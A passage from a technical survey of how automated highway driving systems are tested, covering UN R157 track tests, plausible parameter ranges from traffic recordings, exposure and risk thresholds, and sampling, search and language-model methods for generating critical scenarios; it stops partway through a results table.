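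*Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer planner that explicitly uses a corridor. The planner searches the road ahead in steps of 0.1 s for free strips at least 2.8 m wide, which is the car's width plus 0.5 m on each side. It links these strips into a corridor and calculates a path inside it. In 6,900 scenarios from the highD recordings of German motorways, the planner found a valid path throughout in 97.0% of cases, and each planning cycle took 54 ms on average.

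That rate describes mostly ordinary traffic, and the three emergencies Lu and colleagues present in detail are cut-ins. Two vehicles abreast would expose a weakness in the design, because the part that guarantees a collision-free path chooses only the sideways movement, while a neural network sets the speed. Two cars in the middle of their lanes leave only 1.6 m between them, so the planner would find no corridor there and would plan only as far as the last free strip. The ego vehicle would then have to brake, and braking depends on the neural network, which has no such guarantee. Lu and colleagues also assume that the system predicts the other vehicles' movements accurately.

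*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) compared steering with braking in 1,880 simulations with different speeds, TTCs and levels of grip. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions and reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. The simulations were set at a T-junction, where stopping and steering were about equally difficult, so the figures don't apply to a motorway. By the simple calculation above, steering should have a larger advantage on a motorway if the next lane is free and none if it is blocked.

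### Shrinking the drivable area

Most measures of criticality described earlier leave out steering, so they give the same result whether or not the next lane is free. The drivable area accounts for steering. It consists of all the places the ego vehicle could reach by a given moment without a collision and from which it can still avoid one until the end of the period studied. A second vehicle ahead makes this area smaller even if the TTC to the first is unchanged.

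Althoff and Lutz, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, use this area to turn harmless scenarios into critical ones. They choose a small target area and look for starting positions and speeds that minimise

Σ w × (A − target area)²

Here A is the drivable area at one time step, w is the weight given to that step, and the sum runs over all steps. The method works as follows:

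1. Calculate the drivable area over time for the original scenario.
2. Change each vehicle's starting position or speed slightly, one value at a time, and measure how much the area changes.
3. Assume that these effects are proportional and add up, and calculate the combination of changes that brings the area closest to the target.
4. If this leaves no drivable area, a crash has become unavoidable. Halve the change in the most influential value repeatedly until some area reappears, and try the next value if that doesn't help.
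5. Repeat until the result hardly improves.

In one example, the ego vehicle drove at 14 m/s in the left lane of a city road in Munich, with a parked car ahead and other cars in the right lane or behind. The method moved the cars in the right lane closer together, nearly blocking that lane, and raised the ego vehicle's speed to 17.9 m/s. The ego vehicle could still move into a gap, but then had to swerve again because the car ahead was slower. The calculation took 5.6 s on a laptop processor.

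Althoff and Lutz reduced the room to escape, and a blocked next lane resulted without their specifying it. This suggests that two vehicles in adjacent lanes are a basic kind of critical scenario, not just a designer's invention. The example doesn't show how much the blocked lane contributed, because the ego vehicle also became faster. At 17.9 m/s (about 64 km/h), the last moments to brake and to steer are only about 0.1 s apart, compared with 1.3 s at 130 km/h, so blocking the next lane should matter much more at motorway speeds.

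Klischat and Althoff's follow-up, *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, also varies how the other vehicles accelerate and prevents them from colliding with each other. It uses a different search method, which a later section covers. It keeps only scenarios with some drivable area left, so a collision-free path always exists, and the difficulty doesn't depend on the planner under test. This avoids a common problem with searches for crashes, which may find only crashes that no vehicle could have avoided.

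The guaranteed path exists for a vehicle that knows in advance how all other road users will move, and a real system may have no good reason to choose it. The guarantee also covers only the period under study, 3 s in Klischat and Althoff's examples. With their maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², that is just long enough to stop from 14.85 m/s, the speed in their highway example, but much too short to stop from 130 km/h. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at that higher speed when two stopped cars block both lanes 100 m ahead. After 3 s of braking at 5 m/s², it is 14 m away and moving at 76 km/h, so a crash is inevitable even though it still has some drivable area.

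### Blocked lane changes in R157

The United Nations text has no track test with two lead vehicles abreast. It does test whether a system refrains from changing lane when the next lane is occupied. For systems that can change lane, which includes every system approved for more than 60 km/h, authorities must run tests in which these vehicles prevent a lane change:

- a vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane
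- an equally fast vehicle following in the next lane
- a vehicle driving beside the ego vehicle

In another test, a vehicle starts to move into the same space as the ego vehicle, which has to react. All of these tests assess whether the system checks beside and behind the vehicle before changing lanes, but none requires it to detect that the next lane is blocked farther ahead.

The requirements behind the tests are also most precise about traffic from behind. In an ordinary lane change, the system must leave an approaching vehicle enough room to stay at least as far back as the ego vehicle travels in 1 s, without braking harder than 3 m/s². The approaching vehicle is assumed to start braking 0.4 s after the ego vehicle begins to cross the marking. A car approaching at 130 km/h must therefore be at least 60 m behind an ego vehicle driving at 80 km/h. If the system has detected the car's full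 width for less than a second, the delay rises to 1.4 s and the required distance to 74 m.

When a slow vehicle is ahead in the next lane, the system has to follow general rules about free space and following distance. It may start an ordinary lane change only if it predicts that it will finish before coming to a standstill, so that it doesn't stop across two lanes.

R157 allows an emergency swerve to cross a lane marking only if this is at least as safe as braking and does not cause another collision or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake "unmanageably", a term the regulation doesn't define. The system should aim to avoid such a swerve if the danger was within its detection range before it became an emergency. It is unclear whether this covers a stopped car that was within range but hidden behind the lead vehicle.

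### Whether the missing test matters

There is a good case that leaving out the second vehicle doesn't matter much. A system that can stop for any blocked lane in plain view, as R157 requires, never needs to move into the next lane, so a vehicle there makes no difference. The reference drivers can't steer, so a second vehicle would not change which collisions count as preventable. The track tests are a minimum, so an authority worried about the end of a traffic jam can add a test for it.

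This argument works only if the system recognises the obstacle in time to stop. In a cut-out it may not, and avoiding a collision can then depend on steering. In the earlier example at 100 km/h, the 2.0 s headway alone gives the ego vehicle twice the time it needs to sidestep the obstacle, however late the lead vehicle swerves. A system could therefore pass the cut-out test by steering into an empty lane and then crash in traffic, where that lane is often occupied.

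In the cut-out test, the lead vehicle swerves into the next lane to avoid a stopped car, so there are two vehicles ahead. R157 doesn't specify what the lead vehicle does after changing lanes. It soon leaves plenty of room if it drives on, but if it brakes hard, as a startled driver might, it and the stopped car can block both lanes.

Two vehicles abreast may also be harder to detect correctly. A radar with the 2° resolution used earlier can separate two cars 3.5 m apart only within about 100 m. Beyond that distance, they may merge into one wide echo that resembles a bridge or a sign across the road. A system driving at 130 km/h has to decide to brake before it gets within that distance. R157's blocked-lane tests don't cover this, since none of them requires a second target in the next lane.

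The gap therefore seems minor for systems that rely on braking, but significant for those that rely on swerving. An authority could largely close it by repeating the cut-out test with a slow or stationary target in the next lane. In some of these runs a collision would be unavoidable, and the system should then brake as hard as it can and stay out of the occupied lane.

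## Which parameter values are plausible

The parameter values chosen for a test largely determine its result. Almost any system can follow a lead vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s², but no system can avoid a slow car that swerves in 1 m ahead. Engineers therefore look for values that are "critical but plausible". They argue that a test is useful only if the situation is hard to handle, and fair only if it can occur.

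### Fair and hard

A car's failure in an impossible situation is not evidence about its safety on the road, and designing for that situation can make the car worse. For example, to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that stops instantly from 130 km/h, Model 1, the R157 reference driver that only reacts, would need a headway of 3.8 s. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

A lead vehicle can, however, stop almost instantly, far faster than its tyres allow, if it hits a stationary truck. If a lead car does so at 100 km/h and model 1 is following 2.0 s behind, model 1 hits the wreck at about 83 km/h. "Can occur" is therefore too weak a standard, since it admits nearly everything. R157 requires a system to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable", which means likely enough in real traffic that the system should be ready for them, but it doesn't define the phrase numerically.

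Testing requires easy scenarios as well as difficult ones, because easy scenarios, such as the one with the manhole lid, expose systems that overreact.

Plausibility is also an awkward filter for a field that is trying to prevent deaths, which often follow rare or strange events, such as a trailer lying across two lanes at night. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022) deals with this by sorting collisions according to whether they are foreseeable and whether they are preventable:

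| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The system must avoid the collision | The system must reduce the harm |
| Unforeseeable | Developers learn from the case after release | Society relies on law, insurance and medical care |

This division of labour is sensible, but much depends on who declares an event unforeseeable. The framework also leaves out "pre-critical" situations, such as driving behind a vehicle whose load might fall off. The association argues that a car that kept braking for such loads would endanger the traffic around it. That seems right for hard braking, but it is a less convincing reason to leave the situation out of scenario tests altogether, since a system could drop back a little instead.

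### What recorded traffic contains

Watching traffic is the most direct way to find out which parameter values are plausible. The highD drone recordings of German motorways, used in several studies described above, date from 2017 and 2018. They last a little over 16 hours and cover about 90,000 cars and 20,000 trucks, which drove some 44,500 km in total. Drivers don't notice the drone, whereas a measurement car covered in sensors might change how they behave.

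Tenbrock, König and colleagues searched these recordings for the situations in R157 (*The ConScenD Dataset*, 2021). At the time, the regulation allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, so they kept only cases in which the ego vehicle started at 70 km/h or less. For a braking lead vehicle, they also required a deceleration of at least 2 m/s², to exclude ordinary speed adjustments. This left 136 cut-ins and 38 braking cases.

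Few lead vehicles braked harder than 2.5 m/s², the strongest braking reached 3.3 m/s², and none braked to a stop. R157's track test requires at least 6 m/s². The recordings contain braking above 6 m/s², but the speed filter removed much of it because it occurred at higher speeds. The cut-ins were more useful for designing tests. Headway at the start of a cut-in was most often between one and two seconds, and eight cut-ins began less than 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle.

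Thirty-eight cases are too few to show that 6 m/s² is implausible at low speed, and German motorways are a poor source of data on slow traffic. Tenbrock and colleagues also discarded any manoeuvre that began or ended outside the drone's view. A car at 130 km/h crosses the 420 m section in under 12 s, so this rule favours short manoeuvres.

Stationary blockers were almost absent, because the recordings show normally flowing traffic. Their absence is weak evidence of how often drivers meet them. If one vehicle a day breaks down in a traffic lane on every 100 km of motorway and stays there for 15 minutes, the chance that any of the 60 recordings, which cover 110,000 journeys, would show one is about 0.5%. Yet at that rate, someone who drives 15,000 km a year on motorways would pass such a vehicle, on their own side of the road, about three times in four years.

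Tenbrock and colleagues converted each recorded case into a simulation file, which lost some detail. The simulated lead vehicle slows along a smooth curve, while some real drivers brake in steps, and the simulated and real speeds differ by 4.5 km/h on average. The simulated lane changes are slightly gentler than the real ones. These errors make tests easier, so a scenario may be milder than the event it came from.

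### How rare is too rare

Setting limits from recordings requires deciding how rare an event must be before a system may ignore it. A simple rule is to keep the middle 99% of observed values. Japanese researchers have used this kind of cut-off, fitting a separate curve to each parameter.

Ignoring the same percentage of extreme cases in every scenario excludes more cases per hour of driving in common scenarios than in rare ones. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) used data from 20 experienced drivers who took turns in one instrumented car on a fixed route in good weather. In 63 hours, they met 1,300 braking lead vehicles and 297 cut-ins. If a developer ignored the most extreme 1% of each, a driver would meet an ignored braking case about every 5 hours and an ignored cut-in about every 21 hours.

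The two researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, therefore set the limit per hour of driving:

encounters per hour × share of cases outside the range = threshold

Braking lead vehicles occurred 20.6 times an hour. The range has to contain 99.51% of them if the threshold is 0.1 per hour, and 99.95% if it is 0.01 per hour.

They estimated the ranges in two ways. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every observed case and adds the curves up. For extreme value theory, described earlier, they fitted a curve to only the most extreme tenth of the data. The table gives the limits for one parameter of each scenario. A speed ratio of 0.5 means the other vehicle drives half as fast as the ego vehicle.

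| | Density estimate, 0.1 per hour | Density estimate, 0.01 per hour | Extreme values, 0.1 per hour | Extreme values, 0.01 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean deceleration of the lead vehicle | 3.01 m/s² | 5.41 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |
| Lowest speed ratio in a cut-in | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Lowest speed ratio when approaching a slower vehicle | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

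A stopped vehicle has a speed ratio of 0, which is outside all four limits in the bottom row, so by these numbers a stationary car in the lane is not reasonably foreseeable.

de Gelder and Op den Camp chose the thresholds only as an illustration, and they expect that large-scale use would need a much lower one. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year covers 3 million hours. At 0.01 per hour, it would meet 30,000 cases a year outside the range, for each type of scenario. To bring that down to one case a year, the threshold would have to be about one in 3 million hours. As a rough guide, the researchers say, the data must cover as many hours as the threshold implies. A hundred cars recording for eight hours every day would need about ten years.

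Extreme value theory can extend the fitted curve for lead-vehicle braking beyond the data, but the resulting estimates depend heavily on the curve's shape parameter. With the fitted value of 0.05, a mean deceleration of 6 m/s² occurs about once in 13,000 hours and 1 g about once in 3 million hours. With a value of 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from 0.05 using the 130 values available, braking at 1 g occurs about once in 13,000 hours, and the fleet would meet it more than 200 times a year instead of once.

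The two methods also disagree by 2 m/s² at the lower threshold, where both extrapolate beyond the 63 hours of data. De Gelder and Op den Camp address this kind of disagreement when they say that neither their own limits nor those from the Japanese method can be called better, because there is no objective truth to compare them with.

### Physical limits and agreed limits

Physical limits rule out some parameter values even where data are lacking. With a friction coefficient of 1, a car can brake at no more than 1 g, and the Japanese framework uses this as its upper limit for lead vehicles. The framework also excludes a car that moves sideways at 3 m/s while driving at 10 km/h, because the sideways speed would exceed the car's total speed of 2.8 m/s.

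Physical limits on parameters are usually loose. The framework allows sideways speeds up to 3.0 m/s, although its highest value derived from Japanese traffic is 1.8 m/s. It also lets the simulated car reach 3.0 m/s instantly, so a test can stay within the limit on every parameter and still contain a movement that no real car can make. The simulated car can cross a sideways gap of 1.6 m in 0.5 s, while a real car accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² would need 0.9 s.

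For cut-ins, the framework's basic range covers vehicles driving up to 40 km/h slower than the ego vehicle. That was ample for a system limited to 60 km/h, but at 130 km/h it would leave out the everyday case of a truck pulling out at 80 km/h. Applicants may adjust the ranges to their own driving conditions, and for fast systems they clearly should. A chapter in the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's 2026 edition explains how to derive foreseeable ranges from real traffic, using a highway cut-in as the example.

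Besides traffic, the framework treats the weather, the sensors and the road surface as "disturbances". ISO 34502, the international standard for limited-access highways, divides critical scenarios along the same lines. Some limits come from the duties of road authorities. On Japanese motorways, for example, a system should cope with a friction coefficient down to 0.3 and ruts up to 25 mm deep, because the authority is supposed to repair or close anything worse. For rain, brightness and the height of the sun, the framework calls for statistical limits but does not specify a probability.

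Limits on how other drivers are assumed to behave can also come from agreement. IEEE 2846-2022 lists the assumptions that a safety model has to make about other road users, such as the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. Molin and colleagues used that assumption in simulation and discarded any run in which the lead vehicle braked harder. This keeps the search for failures away from implausible cases, but which runs are discarded depends on the limit chosen. Most modern cars can brake at about 9 m/s² on a dry road. A limit of 6 m/s² would assume that drivers choose not to brake harder than that, and would leave out runs with braking between 6 and 9 m/s² that can occur in real traffic.

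DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, proposes that the regulator list broad families of common situations and the manufacturer justify how extreme the values in each family should be. The regulator then does not have to guess the limits of a system it did not design. The manufacturer would have to find a "severity envelope", the set of worst cases for which a safe response implies a safe response to everything milder.

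The assumption that milder cases are always easier can be wrong. The simulated RSS driver described earlier avoids many fast cut-ins but hits a car that drifts very slowly into its lane. A manufacturer who tested only the fastest lane changes would miss that failure. Manufacturers also benefit from a small envelope, so someone independent should check their justification for it.

### Why parameters can't be limited one by one

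Speed, headway and deceleration depend on each other. Suppose a test combines a speed, a headway and a deceleration that each occur in 1% of braking cases. If the three were independent, the combination would occur once in a million cases, or about once every 49,000 hours at the rate of braking cases in the Dutch data. If they always occurred together, it would occur about once every 5 hours. Separate limits on the three parameters therefore don't show how rare the combination is.

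Ignoring the connections between parameters can produce impossible tests. ConScenD describes braking by its initial speed, final speed and duration. Braking from 60 km/h to a standstill is ordinary, and so is braking for one second. But stopping from 60 km/h in one second would require an average deceleration of 16.7 m/s², far more than road tyres can deliver.

Other combinations are possible but hard to believe. At the lower threshold, the Dutch range for cut-ins extends down to a gap of 0.9 m and a speed ratio of 0.10. At that corner of the range, a car doing 13 km/h moves in 0.9 m ahead of an ego vehicle doing 130 km/h, and they collide 0.03 s later. de Gelder and Op den Camp criticise the Japanese method for treating parameters as independent, and their own density estimate accounts for the dependence between them. But they then draw a box around the result, and the box includes the combinations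 at its corners even if no driver has ever produced them. Many different boxes also satisfy the same threshold.

The opposite error is to dismiss a common combination. Heavy rain shortens the range of cameras and lidar and makes the road slippery at the same time. If each of these effects occurred 1% of the time, a designer who treated them as independent would estimate that they coincide 0.01% of the time, when the true figure could be close to 1%.

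For its tests of vehicle stability, the Japanese framework combines the worst values: a friction coefficient of 0.3, a crosswind of 10 m/s and a curve with a radius of 460 m at 100 km/h. This seems reasonable, because storms bring wind and water together and will eventually reach every curve. It is also very demanding. Grip limits total acceleration to 2.9 m/s². On a flat road, following the curve requires 1.7 m/s² laterally, so the vehicle can brake at no more than 2.4 m/s² and needs 159 m to stop.

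One remedy is to replace separate ranges with rules that connect the parameters. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) works with scenarios defined this way. A rule can, for example, limit distance and relative speed together. The drawback is that a computer can no longer pick each value at random from its own range and has to solve the whole set of rules to find a valid combination.

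The number of parameters also matters. Three parameters with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations, but eight give 100 million, too many for any recording to show how likely each one is. With too few parameters, the designer has to assume the remaining details, for example that every driver brakes smoothly. *Scenario based assessment of automated driving systems* proposes checking the simplification by replaying recorded scenarios exactly as they happened, running the same scenarios in simplified form, and comparing how the system performs. If the results differ, the simplified description has left out something important.

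Recorded combinations of parameter values are known to be possible, but a catalogue limited to them would leave out other possible combinations that were never recorded. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues therefore generate new values from the observed ones and measure how well the resulting set represents real traffic (*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*).

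### From exposure to risk

Exposure, the number of encounters per hour, is only one part of risk. A simple estimate of the risk of death multiplies three quantities:

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a collision × probability of death in a collision

de Gelder and Op den Camp estimated the first two. They drew scenarios from their fitted distributions and simulated a human driver who reacts after 0.92 s on average and brakes at up to 6 m/s². The last column below is the result of multiplying the two.

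| | Encounters per hour | Probability of a collision | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking lead vehicle | 20.6 | 0.00078 | 62 hours |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | 0.0021 | 103 hours |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.6 | 0.000003 | 85,000 hours |

A single cut-in is almost three times as dangerous as a single braking lead vehicle, but braking is so much more common that it causes more collisions. (The figure for slower vehicles is very uncertain.)

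These figures can't be right as absolute numbers. Together, they imply a collision every 39 hours, or every few thousand kilometres, for a driver modelled as skilled and attentive. American drivers, including drunk and distracted drivers, have a police-reported crash about every 800,000 km. Unreported minor crashes can't explain a difference that large. The simulated driver follows at a headway of only 1.2 s and, unlike real drivers, gets no warning from traffic farther ahead. The density estimate may also produce combinations that real drivers avoid. The researchers say the simulations need checking before anyone uses them to judge real risk.

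The third quantity makes a large difference. By Joksch's formula, given earlier, a collision between two equal cars at a closing speed of 25 km/h has a fatality probability of about 1 in 7,000. If a car hits a stationary one at 130 km/h without braking, the probability is about 1 in 10. One such crash adds as much to the expected number of deaths as about 730 of the slower ones.

This is the best answer to the worry about rare events, and it is a reason not to base a cut-off on frequency alone. If 0.01 per hour is an acceptable threshold for cut-ins that end in minor collisions, the equivalent threshold for an unbraked crash into a stopped car is about once in 73,000 hours. No recording described here covers nearly that much driving. R157 avoids the problem by requiring the blocked-lane test regardless of the statistics, which is probably the right policy for any scenario with such a severe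 worst outcome.

### Exposure, complexity and danger

The international standard ISO 34505:2025 covers this kind of judgement. According to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, it rates test scenarios by their exposure, complexity and danger, and defines a general method for turning them into test cases. Chinese and German experts led its development, which began in September 2022.

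The same scenario can score high on one of the three ratings and low on another. Dense stop-and-go traffic is common and complex but rarely kills anyone, while a stopped car on an empty motorway at night is rare and simple but can be deadly. Averaging the ratings might well rank the traffic jam higher, so it is safer to keep them separate and let a very high danger rating justify a test by itself.

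Complexity needs its own rating because most tests involve far fewer vehicles than real traffic. Ponn and colleagues counted the vehicles in the 67,455 highD scenarios in which another road user would force the ego vehicle to respond. The median was seven, including the ego vehicle. Only 0.59% of the scenarios involved just two vehicles, as in the standard test of one car braking behind another on an otherwise empty track.

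A set of tests can also be poor because the tests are too similar, even if each one is good. Ten braking tests with decelerations between 5.9 and 6.1 m/s² reveal little more than one such test. Putze and colleagues measure the quality of a set by its diversity. They first calculate the distance between two scenarios from the positions, speeds and accelerations of all the vehicles over time. One version compares the scenarios moment by moment. Another, dynamic time warping, first stretches or compresses time, so that the same manoeuvre started a second later still counts as similar. A "quality function" then combines the distances into a single score for the set, which developers can use to compare ways of generating scenarios.

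Selecting tests for diversity can favour implausible ones. If the rules for a cut-in allow a car to pull out at 13 km/h less than a metre ahead, including that case will tend to raise the diversity score because it is very unlike all the others. The rules have to exclude it before test generation starts.

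## From parameter ranges to individual tests

A lead vehicle that slows down and stops is one of the simplest logical scenarios. Foretellix's *Lead vehicle and stop*, a page from the documentation of a company that makes test software, gives ranges for three starting values:

- the ego vehicle's speed, from 0 to 150 km/h
- the time gap between the vehicles, from 1 to 5 s
- the lead vehicle's speed relative to the ego vehicle, from −70 to +35 km/h

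These ranges contain an unlimited number of concrete scenarios. Testers can run only some of them, and a system may pass or fail depending on which ones they choose.

### The size of a grid

The obvious method is to space each parameter's values evenly and run every combination. Including the lead vehicle's deceleration and the time its brakes take to build up, there are five parameters, so ten values for each make 100,000 runs. If each run lasts 20 s, one simulator working in real time would take 23 days. A test track that manages one run every five minutes, eight hours a day, would take almost three years. Halving the spacing, to 19 values per parameter, raises the number of runs to about 2.5 million.

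Most of these runs are wasted. For example, in a smaller grid, both vehicles start at the same speed and the lead vehicle reaches its full deceleration immediately. The ego vehicle is the automated system from the section on braking lead vehicles, which brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s. Ten speeds from 0 to 150 km/h, ten headways from 1 to 5 s and ten lead-vehicle decelerations from 1 m/s² to 1 g make 1,000 runs. According to the headway formula from that section, the system crashes in 14 of them. All 14 have a speed above 80 km/h, a headway below 1.5 s and a lead vehicle that brakes harder than 7.8 m/s². In another 100 runs, both vehicles start at rest, so nothing happens.

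The grid also locates the limit only roughly. At 100 km/h and 1 g, the system crashes at a headway of 1.0 s and passes at the next value, 1.44 s. The true limit is 1.25 s. Testers could narrow the interval to about 0.01 s with five more runs, halving it each time. This works only if the system passes every test on one side of the limit and fails every test on the other.

### Values set by a rule or an authority

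Consumer tests and some regulations avoid the problem by fixing the values. In the braking test that Euro NCAP used through 2025, both cars drove at 50 km/h, and combining two gaps with two decelerations gave four runs. These cost little, and anyone can repeat them. But none of them is near the corner of the grid where the example system crashes, so that system would pass all four.

Under R157, the approval authority **picks the values**, and the selection has to include difficult and unavoidable cases if any exist. For a braking lead vehicle, it could proceed like this:

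1. Choose a speed within the system's range, for example 130 km/h.
2. Choose a headway and simulate the reference driver against a range of lead-vehicle decelerations.
3. Sort the results into avoidable, difficult and unavoidable.
4. Pick test values from the last two groups.

With model 1 and a headway of 2.0 s, as calculated earlier, these steps give difficult cases but none in which a crash is unavoidable. With a headway of 1.0 s, which could arise after a cut-in, the simulated driver crashes once the lead vehicle brakes harder than about 6.4 m/s².

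The manufacturer knows the ranges but not the exact values the authority will pick, so it has to prepare for the full ranges. However, a small number of picks can miss failures. If a system fails in 5% of the cases the authority might choose, ten random picks have only a 40% chance of including a failure, and it takes 59 picks to reach 95%.

### Sampling from traffic

Random sampling draws parameter values as often as they occur on the road. Testers fit a probability distribution to recorded traffic, draw values from it, simulate each case and count the crashes. This estimates how often the system would crash, which neither a grid nor a set of picked values can do.

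The method is slow when crashes are rare. In the Dutch simulations described in the previous section, the human driver model hit a braking lead vehicle once in about 1,300 runs. An estimate with a standard error of 10% needs about 100 crashes and therefore 128,000 runs. The same precision for a slower vehicle ahead requires 33 million runs. According to the Dutch researchers' fitted curve, very hard braking, with a mean deceleration of 6 m/s², occurs only once in some 270,000 braking cases.

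**Importance sampling** draws the dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If p is the probability of a case in traffic and q is the probability with which the testers draw it, each crash counts as p/q instead of 1:

crash probability = (sum of p/q over all runs that end in a crash) / (number of runs)

Suppose one braking event in 10,000 is very hard, and the system crashes in a fifth of those and in no others. The true crash probability is 1 in 50,000, and random sampling would need 5 million runs to produce 100 crashes. If the testers draw very hard braking half the time, 1,000 runs include about 500 such cases and 100 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the formula gives 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 1 in 50,000.

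The saving depends on testers knowing in advance which cases are dangerous. A single crash among the 500 ordinary cases would count as about two crashes and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Without such a crash, the 500 runs show with 95% confidence only that the system crashes in fewer than about 0.6% of ordinary cases, a limit 300 times the estimate. Importance sampling is therefore efficient for failures that testers expect, but it can miss others.

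A related method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Testers run 1,000 random cases, keep the 100 with the smallest gaps, generate new cases from those, and repeat. Five stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 100,000 after about 5,000 runs.

The Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, adds up failures in easy, critical and impossible cases without correcting for how often each kind occurs in traffic (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*). In one analysis, 25 of 104 crashes were not the ego vehicle's fault. The leaderboard score can rank systems on the benchmark, but it can't be converted into a crash rate.

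### Searching for small safety margins

Search methods don't estimate how often a system crashes. They use the results of earlier runs to find cases that bring it closer to a crash. A genetic algorithm, one common kind, works in rounds:

1. Simulate a set of random cases and score each one, for example by its smallest gap or lowest time to collision.
2. Select the most dangerous cases and combine them in pairs, taking the speed from one and the headway from the other.
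3. Change some values slightly at random.
4. Simulate the new cases and start again.

Klischat and Althoff use this kind of evolutionary search to shrink the drivable area. In the small grid above, such a search would probably reach the corner with the 14 crashes after a few rounds, because shorter headways and harder braking both reduce the smallest gap.

The search would then tend to stay there. Combining the most dangerous cases makes the cases in each round more alike, so the search may return hundreds of versions of one crash. To prevent this, Javanmardi and colleagues presented an algorithm in November 2026 that groups similar cases into "species" and carries the most dangerous member of each into the next round, even if other species contain worse crashes. They compared two definitions of similarity. One used the scenario's parameters, which were the other vehicle's speed and both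 vehicles' entry times. The other used the geometry at the most critical moment, described by the angle between the vehicles' headings and by the direction from the ego vehicle to the other one.

Each search simulated 500 cases per round for 60 rounds. At an intersection, grouping by parameters produced six critical cases of only two kinds, both with the vehicles at right angles. Grouping by geometry produced four cases, all different, including rear-end collisions, which the first method missed. Over ten repetitions, grouping by geometry also gave more varied results on average.

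The ego vehicle in these tests drove at a constant 18 km/h and never reacted, so the results show that the search finds different crashes, but not that it finds faults in a driving system. The two angles would also do little to distinguish the highway scenarios described here. A stopped car, a braking lead vehicle and an obstacle revealed by a cut-out all lead to a frontal impact with the vehicles pointing the same way, so the algorithm would treat them as one species. Javanmardi and colleagues suggest giving the heading angle less weight on highways. Adding features such as the closing speed, or how long the obstacle had been visible, might work better.

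Another difficulty is that many crashes found by searching are the other vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues collected figures from several studies. Other vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes found with a tool called AV-Fuzzer, and in all 1,109 crashes found with a different method that placed vehicles at random and let them drive at constant speed. Repetition is also common. A tool called DoppelTest produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed only in details that should not have affected the ego vehicle. Testers therefore have to check fault and remove duplicates before they can interpret the number of crashes.

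### Tests generated with language models

A search needs a scenario to start from, and writing one takes expert time. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, had a language model, GPT-5.2, write scenarios from NHTSA's crash reports on automated vehicles. They first sorted the reports into 20 groups and generated one test per group in three steps:

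1. The model rewrites the report as a short description that the simulator can reproduce.
2. It turns the description into values such as speeds, gaps and the type of road.
3. After a first simulation, it adjusts the values to make the smallest gap smaller.

Seventeen of the 20 tests matched the road type, movements and presence of roadworks in the original group. Four of the 20 ended in a crash at the first attempt. In 14 of the other 16, one round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap. The system under test, a simple car-following formula, often hit the cones in roadworks. Standard tests with a car as the target would not reveal this kind of failure.

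The tests are less closely tied to real crashes than the method suggests. The researchers could use only 235 of 2,295 reports, because many had no public description or involved movements that the simulator could not easily reproduce. Only 20 of the 235 crashes happened on a highway. One group of reports contained no useful details about the crash, so the language model made up a plausible one. The tests are still acceptable for finding faults, but they don't measure how common those faults are.

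### Specifying how hard a test must be

A language model can also draft a formal definition of the scenario, which a computer can then check. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time. For a braking lead vehicle, the main conditions are:

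- The lead vehicle brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for 1 s, starting between 0.8 and 2 s into the test.
- An ego vehicle that never reacts would hit it.
- The ego vehicle may respond only 0.6 s after the braking becomes observable.
- From then on, it stays behind the lead vehicle without contact.

An optimisation program starts from ordinary traffic and changes the lead vehicle's motion as little as possible to meet the first two conditions. It then keeps that motion fixed and looks for a response by the ego vehicle. A scenario counted as valid if separate checks confirmed that the danger was real and avoidable. By this measure, 71% of the program's scenarios were valid, compared with 57% for a conventional method with hand-tuned weights. When the researchers dropped this order and let the program move both vehicles to satisfy any condition, it made the ego vehicle safe by moving the lead vehicle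 out of the way, and the share of valid scenarios fell to 1%.

The valid braking tests were nevertheless very easy. In recorded city traffic, the median case required the ego vehicle to brake at 0.5 m/s², hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. The section on criticality describes this problem with an ego vehicle that never reacts. The program made the smallest change that caused a collision, and the collision usually came late in the 5 s test. If the ego vehicle brakes at 0.5 m/s² for the last 3.4 s, it ends up 2.9 m farther back, which can be enough to avoid contact before the test ends. It may still be closing in at that point, so 0.5 m/s² probably understates the braking it would eventually need.

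Zeng and colleagues then added a severity condition. The lead vehicle had to brake to a stop, and by the time the ego vehicle was allowed to respond, it had to need more than a set deceleration to stop behind the lead vehicle.

| Severity condition | Valid scenarios out of 100 | Median braking needed | Scenarios that need at least 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 0.5 m/s² | 1 |
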